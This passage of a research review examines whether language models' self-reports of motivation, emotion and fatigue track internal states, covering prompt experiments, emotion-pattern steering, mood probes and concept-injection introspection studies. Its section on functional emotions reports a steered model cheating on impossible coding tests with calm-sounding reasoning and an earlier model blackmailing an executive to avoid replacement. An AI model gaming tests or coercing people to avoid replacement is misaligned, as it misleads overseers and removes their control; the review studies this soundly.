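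In the choice experiment, a model was told to choose one of two tasks and do it, but the researchers stopped the output once it had chosen. When a model chose the same task twice, it had separately rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. The researchers then attached a message to one task in each pair. On average, the models picked that task 81 percent of the time when offered a reward, 62 percent when threatened with punishment, and 12.5 percent when told the task was futile.

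GPT-4o's choices did not follow its ratings under these messages. The futility message raised its average rating from 81.6 to 85.8, yet the model picked the futile task only 25 percent of the time. The threat of punishment raised its rating to 96.1, the highest under any message, but the model picked the threatened task only 43 percent of the time. An employee who has just been threatened may also claim to be very enthusiastic about a job, then take a different one if offered it.

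### Higher ratings without better work

Mistral's results show how a message can change the rating and the work separately.

| Message | Rating before | Rating after | Performance (1–7) | Judged effort (1–7) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 86.4 | 5.11 | 5.28 | 452 |
| Encouragement | 88.1 | 89.4 | 5.10 | 5.28 | 449 |
| Meaningless | 70.1 | 74.6 | 5.01 | 5.18 | 413 |
| Futile | 80.6 | 73.9 | 4.84 | 5.04 | 388 |

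Encouragement raised Mistral's rating by seven points but did not measurably change its performance. Calling the task meaningless lowered all five measures. Calling it futile barely changed the rating before the task but harmed the work more, though the loss was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

Nahum and colleagues conclude that lowering motivation reliably impairs performance, while raising it helps only some models. Their averages over all five models make that conclusion doubtful. The threat of punishment raised the average rating from 75 to 87 but lowered performance from 5.41 to 4.87, a larger drop than either discouraging message caused. Much of the drop came from Llama, which fell from 5.28 to 3.75. The appeal to legacy also raised ratings, but performance fell to 5.15, about the same as under the futility message.

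Average performance was lower with each of the ten messages than with none, although the difference for the competition message was too small to be significant. Adding almost any message seems to have made the answers slightly worse. Discouragement may have done some extra harm, but the experiment did not include the right comparison, an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

The ratings collected after the task may also be unreliable. For GPT-4o Mini, they match the earlier ratings to three decimal places under all ten messages, which looks like a copying error.

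Longer answers did not always score higher for effort. When GPT-4o faced a loss of money, its answers grew by 17 percent, but the judge's score for effort stayed at 5.83 and performance fell slightly. Gemini's answers averaged 830 tokens when it expected a reward. The limit was 1,000, so many of the longer ones were probably cut off, and a model that wrote more could lose marks for not finishing.

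Asking a model how much effort a task took may be more informative than counting tokens. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate their effort from 1 to 10 after answering questions from 38 kinds of task. In most settings, these ratings predicted wrong answers better than the models' stated confidence did. The ratings were only weakly related to answer length. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, as one would expect if the ratings reflected how hard a task was for the particular model. But larger models could also have learned that systems like them find such tasks easy, and the researchers did not measure effort inside any model.

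### A belief and an instruction in one sentence

The futility message said that the task was "likely too difficult for you" and that the model's effort "will make no real difference". It ended, "there is no point in trying hard." The beginning describes the model's ability and prospects, but the ending also works as an instruction not to try hard. Developers train these models to do what users ask, so a model that gives a shorter answer may just be complying. Calling a task meaningless is similarly ambiguous, since a user who thinks so probably doesn't want a long answer.

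Clarkson's feedback described the task people had just done and didn't advise them how hard to try on the next one. Nahum and colleagues could have matched this feedback more closely by leaving out the final clause. If the answers had then returned to their usual length and quality, that would have shown that the clause caused the drop.

Clarkson also varied what people had actually done. Nahum and colleagues added the same messages to every task, so the futility message was true for counting to a billion but false for explaining a piece of code. They averaged its effects over both kinds of task. Analyzing the two kinds separately would show whether a false message does as much harm as a true one, and whether a reversal like Clarkson's appears. To copy Clarkson's feedback more closely, a study could tell a model that its earlier work had tired or refreshed it.

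The motivation study also had no independent measure of the state the ratings were supposed to describe. Ratings of interest in a task correlated at 0.93 with ratings of motivation, so evidence about interest is relevant here. When Martorell and Bianchi tracked small models over ten-turn conversations, the models' ratings of their own interest rose on average while the probe readings for interest fell. A motivation rating could likewise rise after a pep talk without any matching change inside the model.

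Mistral's rating of its own motivation may not be specific to Mistral. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine evaluations. The correlation was 0.04 when the models predicted directly and 0.24 when they first saw the exact test items. When they saw the items but were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves, it was 0.28. Nahum and colleagues could run a similar check by asking Mistral how motivated another assistant would be after the same encouragement. If that rating also rose by seven points, Mistral's rating of itself would be weak evidence about Mistral in particular.

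### Training a model to believe it is incapable

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) separate belief from instruction most clearly, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained copies of ten open models on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One copy learned the reactions of someone who feels incapable, and another learned those of a capable person to the same events. Other copies learned reactions based on beliefs about being worthy or lovable. The examples rarely named the belief and included no factual questions.

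To test whether the belief had spread, the researchers used a questionnaire written by clinicians, which has 96 situations and six possible replies to each. They counted the reply the model gave the highest probability as its choice. On kinds of question that the training had not covered, the copies chose the reply that matched their belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before.

The researchers then gave factual questions to copies of three of the models. When "I don't know" was an option, the incapable copies chose it 7 to 16 percentage points more often than the capable ones. Without that option, both groups answered about the same number of questions correctly. On questions that both could answer, the incapable copies chose "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often. They were also 9 to 14 points more likely to stop after hearing that an answer was wrong.

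This is much closer to illusory fatigue than the futility experiment is, because the copies had different beliefs about their ability but almost the same ability. However, the belief affected whether they answered and had little effect on how well they did when they had to answer. In Clarkson's working memory study, by contrast, people who felt depleted scored lower.

The comparison between incapable and capable copies can't show which changed more, so part of the gap could come from capable copies becoming too willing to answer. Some effects also had little to do with ability. For example, whether a model gave up on hard problems depended on whether its belief was negative, not on which belief it was.

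Wu and colleagues also put the belief in the prompt, without training. The effects of a model believing it was incapable appeared in three of the four models, but not in Qwen3-8B. Some of these prompts described a whole persona, including how it typically reacts, so they were closer to instructions than the training examples were.

### Criticism, expert roles and threats

Criticism can lower a model's stated confidence in its ability without lowering its performance. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) added encouraging, challenging or critical remarks to prompts for GPT-3.5 and two other models that are now very old. It also had GPT-3.5 score its self-efficacy, meaning its belief that it could do the task. Critical remarks such as "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes" tended to lower that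 score.

Yet GPT-3.5 averaged 58.5 percent on nine difficult tasks after criticism, compared with 56.6 percent without a remark. Nearly all of the gain came from one task, tracking shuffled objects. On the other eight, criticism made almost no difference, while encouragement raised accuracy by about two points. The criticism that lowered self-efficacy most was also among the worst remarks for accuracy, so the two measures were at least somewhat related.

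The gap between report and behaviour also appears when researchers assign a model a personality. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that persona prompts clearly changed how models described their own traits, but the researchers mostly could not tell from a model's behaviour on other tasks whether it had received a persona.

Telling a model that it is an expert doesn't reliably improve its work, though it should if believing in its ability helped the model. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert roles helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the role. But Gemma-2-27b did significantly worse on 22 percent of tasks when it played a highly specialised expert, twice the share on which it did better. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every expert role lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice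 test, and short role descriptions lowered it the least.

On open-ended questions, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found only small overall differences in quality, although the character of the answers changed considerably. An expert role implies both how a model should write and how able it is, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of the belief either.

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that neither rewards nor threats had a meaningful effect on difficult benchmarks, where answers are either right or wrong. According to Search Engine Journal, the messages included a $1,000 tip for a correct answer and a threat to punch the model. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but not in a predictable direction. The judge in the motivation study scored detail and creativity, which a message can change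 even if it doesn't affect whether the model can find a correct answer.

In December 2023, some users suspected that GPT-4 had become lazy because people slow down before the holidays. Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 477 times with a date in May and 477 times with one in December. Willison (2023) posted the results, which showed an average response length of 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that Harvard researcher Ian Arawjo objected to Lynch's statistical test and found no significant difference with a more suitable one. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* adds that Arawjo could not reproduce the result and thought the original difference was too small for users to notice.

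## Emotion-like states inside a model and what the model says about them

Telling a model that effort is pointless can change its work only by changing its activations, which Nahum and colleagues did not measure. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured activations related to emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in which Cognition had noticed context anxiety (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They found that a pattern associated with desperation could make the model cheat at programming tasks, sometimes with no sign of desperation in what it wrote.

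They call this a "functional emotion". The model behaves as a person with that emotion might, and an internal representation of the emotion partly causes this behavior. They don't claim that the model feels anything. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, Nicole Rust compares functional emotions to a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without experiencing remembering.

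### Finding a pattern for each emotion

The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "desperate" and "calm". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour's new fence. They told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, dialogue and thoughts.

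The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged the activations over the 1,200 stories for each word and subtracted the average across all the emotions:

Pattern for "desperate" = average activations in the "desperate" stories − average activations across all emotions

They also removed the main ways in which activations vary in emotionally neutral text, since these probably have little to do with emotion.

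To check the patterns, the researchers measured how strongly each one appeared in a large collection of other documents, and found that each was strongest in passages expressing the matching emotion. They also tested whether the patterns depended on more than emotional words. In one message, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and changed nothing else, the "terrified" pattern became stronger.

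As another check, the researchers had the model choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64, and turned its stated preferences into scores like chess ratings. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" pattern while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

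This shows that the patterns can change a model's stated preferences. But the researchers steered only the words describing the activity, so they may have made the activity seem more pleasant without changing anything like the model's mood.

### "We're at 501k tokens"

During a long session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the "happy" pattern was active when the model noted that the user wanted to continue. The model then wrote, "We're at 501k tokens, so I need to be efficient," and the "happy" pattern fell while the "desperate" pattern rose. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model associates a limited token budget with negative reactions.

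This is the study's only evidence linking a token budget to an internal state, and it comes from one session. The researchers don't give the size of the budget, so we can't tell whether the model was really running low on tokens. If it had the million-token window, nearly half of the window was left.

The "desperate" pattern may also have responded to the wording. "I need to be efficient" sounds urgent, and "urgent" is one of the words the pattern makes the model more likely to write. The researchers could have separated the effect of the budget from that of the wording by changing only the number of tokens, as in their Tylenol test.

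Rust writes that the pattern "adaptively guided Claude's behavior toward a beneficial outcome", because the model decided to work efficiently. But no one steered the pattern in this session, so it may not have influenced the decision. It is also unclear whether the outcome was beneficial. An agent that decides to be efficient may skip unnecessary steps, or it may cut corners, as Cognition's agent did.

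### Cheating without sounding desperate

The researchers did steer the pattern in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers, but the time limit was too short for a list of 100,000. The test lists happened to contain evenly spaced numbers, which can be summed with a simple formula. The model could therefore pass by checking a few of the numbers and applying the formula, but its function would then give wrong answers for some other lists.

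The table shows how often the model cheated across the seven tasks. The researchers set the steering strength at a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations.

| Pattern | Cheating when subtracted | Cheating when added |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | About 5% | About 70% |
| Calm | About 65% | About 10% |

The model cheated on the list task 30 percent of the time without steering. At half the strength used in the table, adding "desperate" raised the rate to 100 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

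Steering probably did not simply damage the model's general ability, because adding and subtracting the same pattern had opposite effects. Unpleasant emotions in general do not seem to cause bad behaviour either. In another test, an earlier version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Adding the "desperate" pattern raised the rate of blackmail from 22 to 72 percent, but adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered it.

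The model's wording did not reliably reveal the steering. When the researchers subtracted "calm" on the list task, the model wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. When they added "desperate", it cheated just as often, but in their example it examined the test lists, explained the formula and wrote the shortcut. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls this reasoning "composed and methodical".

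The researchers did not ask the steered model how it felt, and it might have reported desperation if they had. Still, someone who reads an agent's reasoning for signs of pressure could miss a state that is changing its behaviour. Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns directly while a model is in use. It also warns that training a model not to express negative emotions may leave the patterns in place and teach the model to hide them, which would make its reports even less informative.

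Together with the coding session, these results suggest how a false belief about a token budget could lead to worse work. A low count of remaining tokens might strengthen the "desperate" pattern, which might then make the model cut corners. But the evidence for each step comes from a different task, and no one has tested the two together.

### Following the passage more than a mood

The emotion patterns in Sonnet 4.5 mostly follow the passage the model is reading or writing, whereas a person who is exhausted at noon is usually still tired an hour later. While the model writes a story, for example, the patterns reflect the character's emotions, and afterwards they may return to the assistant's. They also aren't specific to the assistant, since the researchers found nearly the same patterns in conversations between "Person 1" and "Person 2" as in those between a user and an AI.

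Earlier text still affects the emotion-like patterns inside a model. In one test, a user said their marriage had been going really well in one version and really badly in the other, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Just before the model replied, the "happy" pattern was stronger in the version with the good marriage.

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood in the model. They created dialogues in which some characters hid an emotion or talked about something unrelated, and trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the probe was right 39 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. The probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues.

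A lasting state could still exist in a form that this probe can't read. Or the model may look back at the earlier text whenever an emotion becomes relevant. In that case, an agent that receives a token count after every tool call could show the "desperate" pattern each time without a lasting state of desperation.

The researchers expect that models trained on human text also represent fatigue, but they did not study it because AI assistants rarely express fatigue outside role-play. Their list of emotion words does include "tired", "weary", "worn out" and "refreshed", so they have patterns for these words. They could tell a model that its last task was exhausting or refreshing, as Clarkson did with his participants, and see which patterns changed.

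A "weary" pattern inside a model would not be enough to show depletion. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5, and an earlier version that Anthropic had not yet trained to be an assistant, a message from a lonely user who no longer wanted anyone's company but the model's. Just before replying, Sonnet 4.5 showed more of the "weary" pattern than the earlier version. This was the first message of the conversation, so the model could not have been worn out by long effort. The pattern more likely reflected the serious tone of the reply it was about to write.

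Other results support that interpretation. Across eight test messages, the patterns just before a reply correlated at 0.87 with those during its first 20 tokens, which makes it hard to judge a report by checking whether it matches the pattern. When a user praised the model excessively, the finished version wrote that this made it "a bit uncomfortable", and its "uneasy" pattern was stronger than the earlier version's. The report appears accurate, but the pattern may only have reflected what the model was about to say.

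### Ratings before and after the question

To find out whether a report describes a state that was already there, researchers need to measure the state before asking the model about it, as Martorell and Bianchi did. They tested three Llama models, four Gemma models and one Qwen model, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model a question in the copy, such as how happy it was "right now, from 0 to 9". The original conversation continued without the question, so one rating could not influence the next.

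Models often repeat the same digit, which hides small changes. The researchers therefore used the probability that the model gave to each possible digit:

Rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 5 and 0.4 to the digit 6, its average rating, weighted by probability, is 5.4. A user who sees only the digit misses how the probability was divided.

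The researchers built separate probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For wellbeing, a model answered 20 neutral questions twice, once instructed to be happy and once instructed to be sad. The probe measures how far the activations lean towards the happy answers. The other probes used similar pairs of instructions.

The table gives averages over the eight models. A link of 1 would mean that when the probe reading rises by one standard deviation, the rating also rises by one standard deviation, after allowing for the general trend over the conversation.

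| Quality | Change in rating, turns 1 to 10 | Change in probe reading, in standard deviations | Link before the question | Link after the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Ratings of wellbeing, focus and interest rose over the ten turns while the probe readings fell. The links were weak for focus and impulsivity, even after the question.

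The links before the question might have been weak because the question asked about "right now" instead of the previous reply. To check this, the researchers also asked the models how they had felt while writing their last response. This strengthened the links by 0.05 at most.

They then steered Llama 3B at different points in the conversation. Steering its last reply before the question moved the probe reading there by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the rating. Steering from the question onwards had 68 to 104 percent of the effect of steering the whole conversation. The rating therefore depended mostly on the model's activations while it read the question and began to answer, although for focus, steering everything before the question had 29 percent of the full effect.

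### How the question changes the reading

On average, all six kinds of rating question shifted the probe readings in the same direction, towards less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive. Readings after a question also typically varied only about a fifth as much as those at the start of an ordinary reply. The question had made the model's state more similar across conversations, which removed much of the variation that the ratings were supposed to capture.

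Part of this may be explained by the format of the questions, which all included an instruction to output only a number. To build the interest probe, the researchers had told the "bored" assistant to keep its responses minimal, so the probe may have registered the upcoming short answer as boredom. That would explain why interest shifted the most, by more than five standard deviations, and why a question about length had almost the same effect as a question about interest. Letting the models answer in full sentences would test this.

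Some of the earlier state remained after the question. The correlation between the ratings and the readings taken after the question rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 in the last four turns. If the question had completely replaced the earlier state, the correlation should not have changed with the length of the conversation.

### Responding to one state and following another

Martorell and Bianchi steered each model along the probe for the quality they were asking about. The model's rating moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 model-quality pairs, but it matched the probe for that quality better than it matched the other three probes in only 9.

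Steering Llama 8B along the wellbeing probe changed its rating of its own wellbeing by 3.35 points. Without steering, however, the rating was linked much more strongly to the interest probe (0.77) than to the wellbeing probe (0.10), so the model's answer about how happy it was mostly followed how interested it appeared to be.

These results are compatible because steering can push a state much further than it moves in an ordinary conversation. A model's wellbeing rating can respond to a large artificial change in wellbeing and still mostly follow interest from turn to turn. In the same way, a café's sales might fall sharply if the owner doubled the prices, but if prices hardly ever change, daily sales will follow something else, such as the weather. The probes may also overlap, so that steering along one affects what another measures.

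A rating can change even when the model isn't responding to the intended quality. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions of the same size. The table shows how many points the rating moved.

| Model | Quality | Steering along its probe | Largest effect of a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Wellbeing | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B | Interest | 0.63 | 0.50 |
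| Llama 3B | Focus | 2.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3B | Impulsivity | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| Llama 1B | Wellbeing | 5.17 | 2.61 |
| Llama 1B | Interest | 0.70 | 3.83 |
| Llama 1B | Focus | −0.03 | 3.96 |
| Llama 1B | Impulsivity | 1.28 | 2.81 |

The probe had a larger effect than every random direction in only four of the eight cases. In Llama 1B, almost any disturbance could change the ratings of interest and focus, so a change in them is weak evidence about either quality. The analyses compared the ratings with activations but not with the models' performance, so we don't know whether a low rating or probe reading for focus goes with worse answers.

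### Is the probe right?

A researcher chooses a probe's name, and the name can be wrong. A "happy" probe might measure cheerful wording, a pleasant topic or the tone of the next reply instead of anything about the model itself.

Martorell and Bianchi tested their probes by steering pairs of replies in opposite directions and asking another model which reply sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. Depending on the model and the quality, it chose the expected reply between 63 and 97 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the probes capture how a reply sounds. But a reply can sound happy without the model being in a happy state, and the researchers had built the probes by telling models to adopt a tone or manner.

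The topic of a conversation can also affect both the rating and the probe's reading. The researchers wrote 40 of the 100 topics to bring out one of the qualities, such as a topic about another rejected job application. In the first turn, the correlation between the rating and the probe's reading at the start of the reply was 0.27 for these topics and 0.13 for everyday ones. To show that a rating tracks the model's state, researchers would need to change the state while keeping the topic the same.

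The topic of a conversation doesn't fully explain the emotion patterns inside a model. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 messages in which the user's emotion would not suit the reply, such as one from a user who was nervous about AI. The patterns at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with those just before the reply. The model therefore represents the emotion of its own reply separately from the user's. Whether that emotion counts as the model's own state depends on whether it is more than the tone of the upcoming reply.

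A revision of Martorell and Bianchi's paper shows how much results can depend on the details of a study. An earlier version, titled *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, reported that Llama 3B's ratings of its interest correlated at 0.76 with probe readings taken before the question asking for a rating. The researchers concluded that small models could track their own emotional states. In the revised version, the corresponding correlation was 0.02. The probe readings for interest and focus rose over the conversations in the earlier version but fell in the revised one.

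The researchers had rebuilt the probes, added conversations and changed the statistics, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. Both sets of probes had passed the same kind of test, separating short texts written to sound interested or focused from ones written to sound bored or distracted. Evidently, two sets of probes can pass that test and still give different results on a conversation.

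A weak link between a rating and a probe therefore doesn't prove that the rating is false, because the probe could be wrong. The steering results depend less on how the probes are labeled, because changing the directions in Llama 3B greatly before the question had little effect on most of its ratings, whatever those directions represent. Concept injection reduces the problem further, because researchers add a known pattern themselves and don't need a probe to detect it.

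## Planted concepts: does the model notice a change made inside it?

When a model is told that it is short of tokens, its report of being short may only repeat the message. Concept injection removes that possibility. Researchers add the pattern for a known concept to the model's activations, leave the text unchanged, and ask the model whether it notices anything. If its answers differ reliably from those it gives without the pattern, the change inside the model must be the cause.

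The invented example of two conversations, with 50,000 and 150,000 tokens left, did not directly set a representation inside the model, so the model could still judge from the extra filler text. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, points out that an experimenter cannot set one particular representation in a person and then ask about it. Clarkson, for example, could influence people only through what he told them.

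### Four requirements for a report

Grounding, the criterion close to tracking, is one of four requirements in Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness.

| Requirement | Meaning | A report that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | A model says it knows something that it doesn't know |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The phrase "a transformer-based language model", learned in training |
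| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text the model has already written | A model reads its own strange answers and concludes that someone has tricked it into breaking its rules |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers something about its state before putting it into words | A model steered towards love begins "I am thinking about", and the likeliest next word is "love" |

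A coding agent that infers from its own hurried notes that it must be running low on context would fail the internality criterion, even if it were right.

The last requirement is the hardest to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. He asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, rather than what it is thinking about. A pattern for bread can push a model to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should push it to say "yes". Martorell and Bianchi's mood ratings lack this extra step, since steering a model towards happiness may simply make a high number more likely.

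### Injecting a thought

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts the activations. To find the pattern for "bread", Lindsey asked a model to tell him about bread and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for other words. For the test itself, he added the result back at the same layer:

Altered activations = original activations + strength × pattern for "bread"

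The prompt said that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, then asked whether the model detected one and, if so, what it was about. The injection started just before that question and continued while the model answered. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the concept's name.

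Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the newest models in the study, succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best setting, with the injection about two thirds of the way through the layers. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one, which suggests a false-alarm rate below about 3 percent. Opus 4 and 4.1 date from 2025, so these rates may not hold for current models.

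Injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. The model usually noticed nothing when the pattern was too weak, and the concept dominated its answer when the pattern was too strong. With "dust", for example, the model described a faint speck of dust as if it could see one. Sometimes the pattern changed the answer without the model reporting it. With "ocean", the model once denied any injected thought but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

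Lindsey checked several simpler explanations. Injecting the same patterns did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. An injected concept might also lead a model to say yes because that answer lets it talk about the concept, so he tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of the injections. The model detected no random patterns until they were as large as a concept pattern at strength 8, and at that size it detected only 9 in 100.

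Models did much worse when the prompt didn't mention injections. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 percent of trials with an injection and 20 percent of trials without one. But only 2 of the 50 replies in trials with an injection showed signs of the injected concept. Ordinary questions about how a model is doing are more like this prompt than the one that explains the experiment.

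### Accepting a word it did not choose

Software can write part of a model's reply for it, and the model then continues as if the words were its own. Lindsey used this to test whether a model checks what it had meant to say. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". He then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident.

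Normally, the model called the filled-in word an accident. When Lindsey went back and injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. It also made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" after the filled-in answer, did not have the same effect. The model apparently used activations from before the answer to judge whether the answer was its own.

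This resembles misattribution, since the model attributes to itself something the researcher did. But Schachter and Singer, and later Clarkson, changed the explanation people had for a feeling, while Lindsey changed the evidence, somewhat like giving a person a false memory of having been about to say "bread". The model's report then matched its mistaken belief, as a rested person's rating of exhaustion matched theirs in Clarkson's experiments.

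The experiment doesn't prove that the model remembers an intention, because the injection might have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. The model's ability to copy the sentence correctly doesn't rule this out, since a person can also read a sentence correctly and be reminded of the wrong thing. The injection worked best at a layer slightly past the middle of the model, and the layer that worked best for noticing injected thoughts had little effect here. Lindsey therefore suspects that the model uses several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to look inward.

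### Noticing something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injected-thought test with 821 words on two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54 percent of its usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32 percent. Neither gave a false alarm, though the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection on one model and 50 on the other.

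The models were much worse at naming the concept. Even at the best layers for naming, they were right only 13 to 14 percent of the time. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", and most were common, concrete, pleasant words. If Qwen had detected part of the concept, its wrong answers would probably have been related to the right one.

Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words on average, and its correct ones after up to 43, depending on the layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the reply began, Qwen reported an injection about as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less if the injection had been in the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects something unusual and then guesses what it is, until the continued injection pushes the right word into the reply.

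If they are right, Lindsey's success rate mixes two abilities, because he counted only answers that named the concept. A report of tiredness could combine them in the same way. A model might correctly detect something unusual in its activations but call it fatigue only because the conversation is long.

Qwen's detection is less specific than the absence of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, in 29 percent of trials with an injection, it said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed with any of these other claims, so a general tendency to say yes does not fully explain its reports.

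### A signal that the answer leaves out

Some models carry information about an injection but deny the injection when asked. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a model during the first exchange of a conversation and removed it before asking about it. The model's first reply was fixed in advance, so its wording could not contain clues about the injection.

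When researchers asked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B directly whether a concept had been injected, it almost always answered no. They also converted the activations at each layer into the answer the model would have given at that point. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100 percent near layer 60 of 64 under some prompts, then fell sharply in the last few layers.

Adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states made the final answers far more sensitive to planted concepts. But the effect of the wording was hard to predict. When the question asked only whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text worked best. With Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

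Training is one likely reason for the denials, because developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or feelings. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 27B by removing the pattern that makes it refuse requests. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent of his study.

| Model and condition | "Yes" after an injection | "Yes" without one |
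|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, normal | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, question only | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with the document | 39.9% | 0.8% |

A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed inside it. But training also seems to make the reports depend more on whether there was a change. Before its later training, Gemma's answer was yes about 40 percent of the time, with or without an injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, false alarms fell to almost zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

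Ferrara tested whether eight open models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, could tell a real internal change from a sham. None answered better than chance, and their pooled score was 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe could still detect the changes from the activations in the two models where Ferrara tried it. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident after a real change, and its confidence alone scored 0.647.

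Special training can produce much better reports. A model trained for Ferrara's task correctly classified 100 changes and 100 shams in a test with patterns it had not seen in training. Macar and colleagues trained a single pattern that, when added to Gemma's activations, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They think it mostly strengthened an ability the model already had. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, warn that training may instead give a model a new mechanism for one task. Either way, accurate reports from specially trained models don't show that an ordinary model's reports are accurate.

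### Gate heads and router heads

Free-form answers need a judge, and the judge can make mistakes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* avoids this with a multiple-choice task. The researchers show the model ten words and either inject a concept at one of them or leave all ten unchanged. The model must give the position of the altered word or answer "none". The researchers read its choice from the first token of its reply, before it has written anything that could serve as a clue.

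The researchers tested three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and six ways of labelling the positions. On average, the models picked the right position on 44 to 66 percent of trials with an injection, compared with 10 percent for guessing among the ten positions. But the researchers had searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that worked best and used a third of them for the final test, so these figures describe the easiest concepts for these models.

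One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, also often raised false alarms. When the researchers labelled the positions with digits in a shuffled order, it reported an injection in 26 of 30 unaltered prompts. It named the right position in 36 percent of the altered ones, so it could partly locate injections but usually failed to recognise when there were none.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads that produced each model's answers. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each model, 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it chose.

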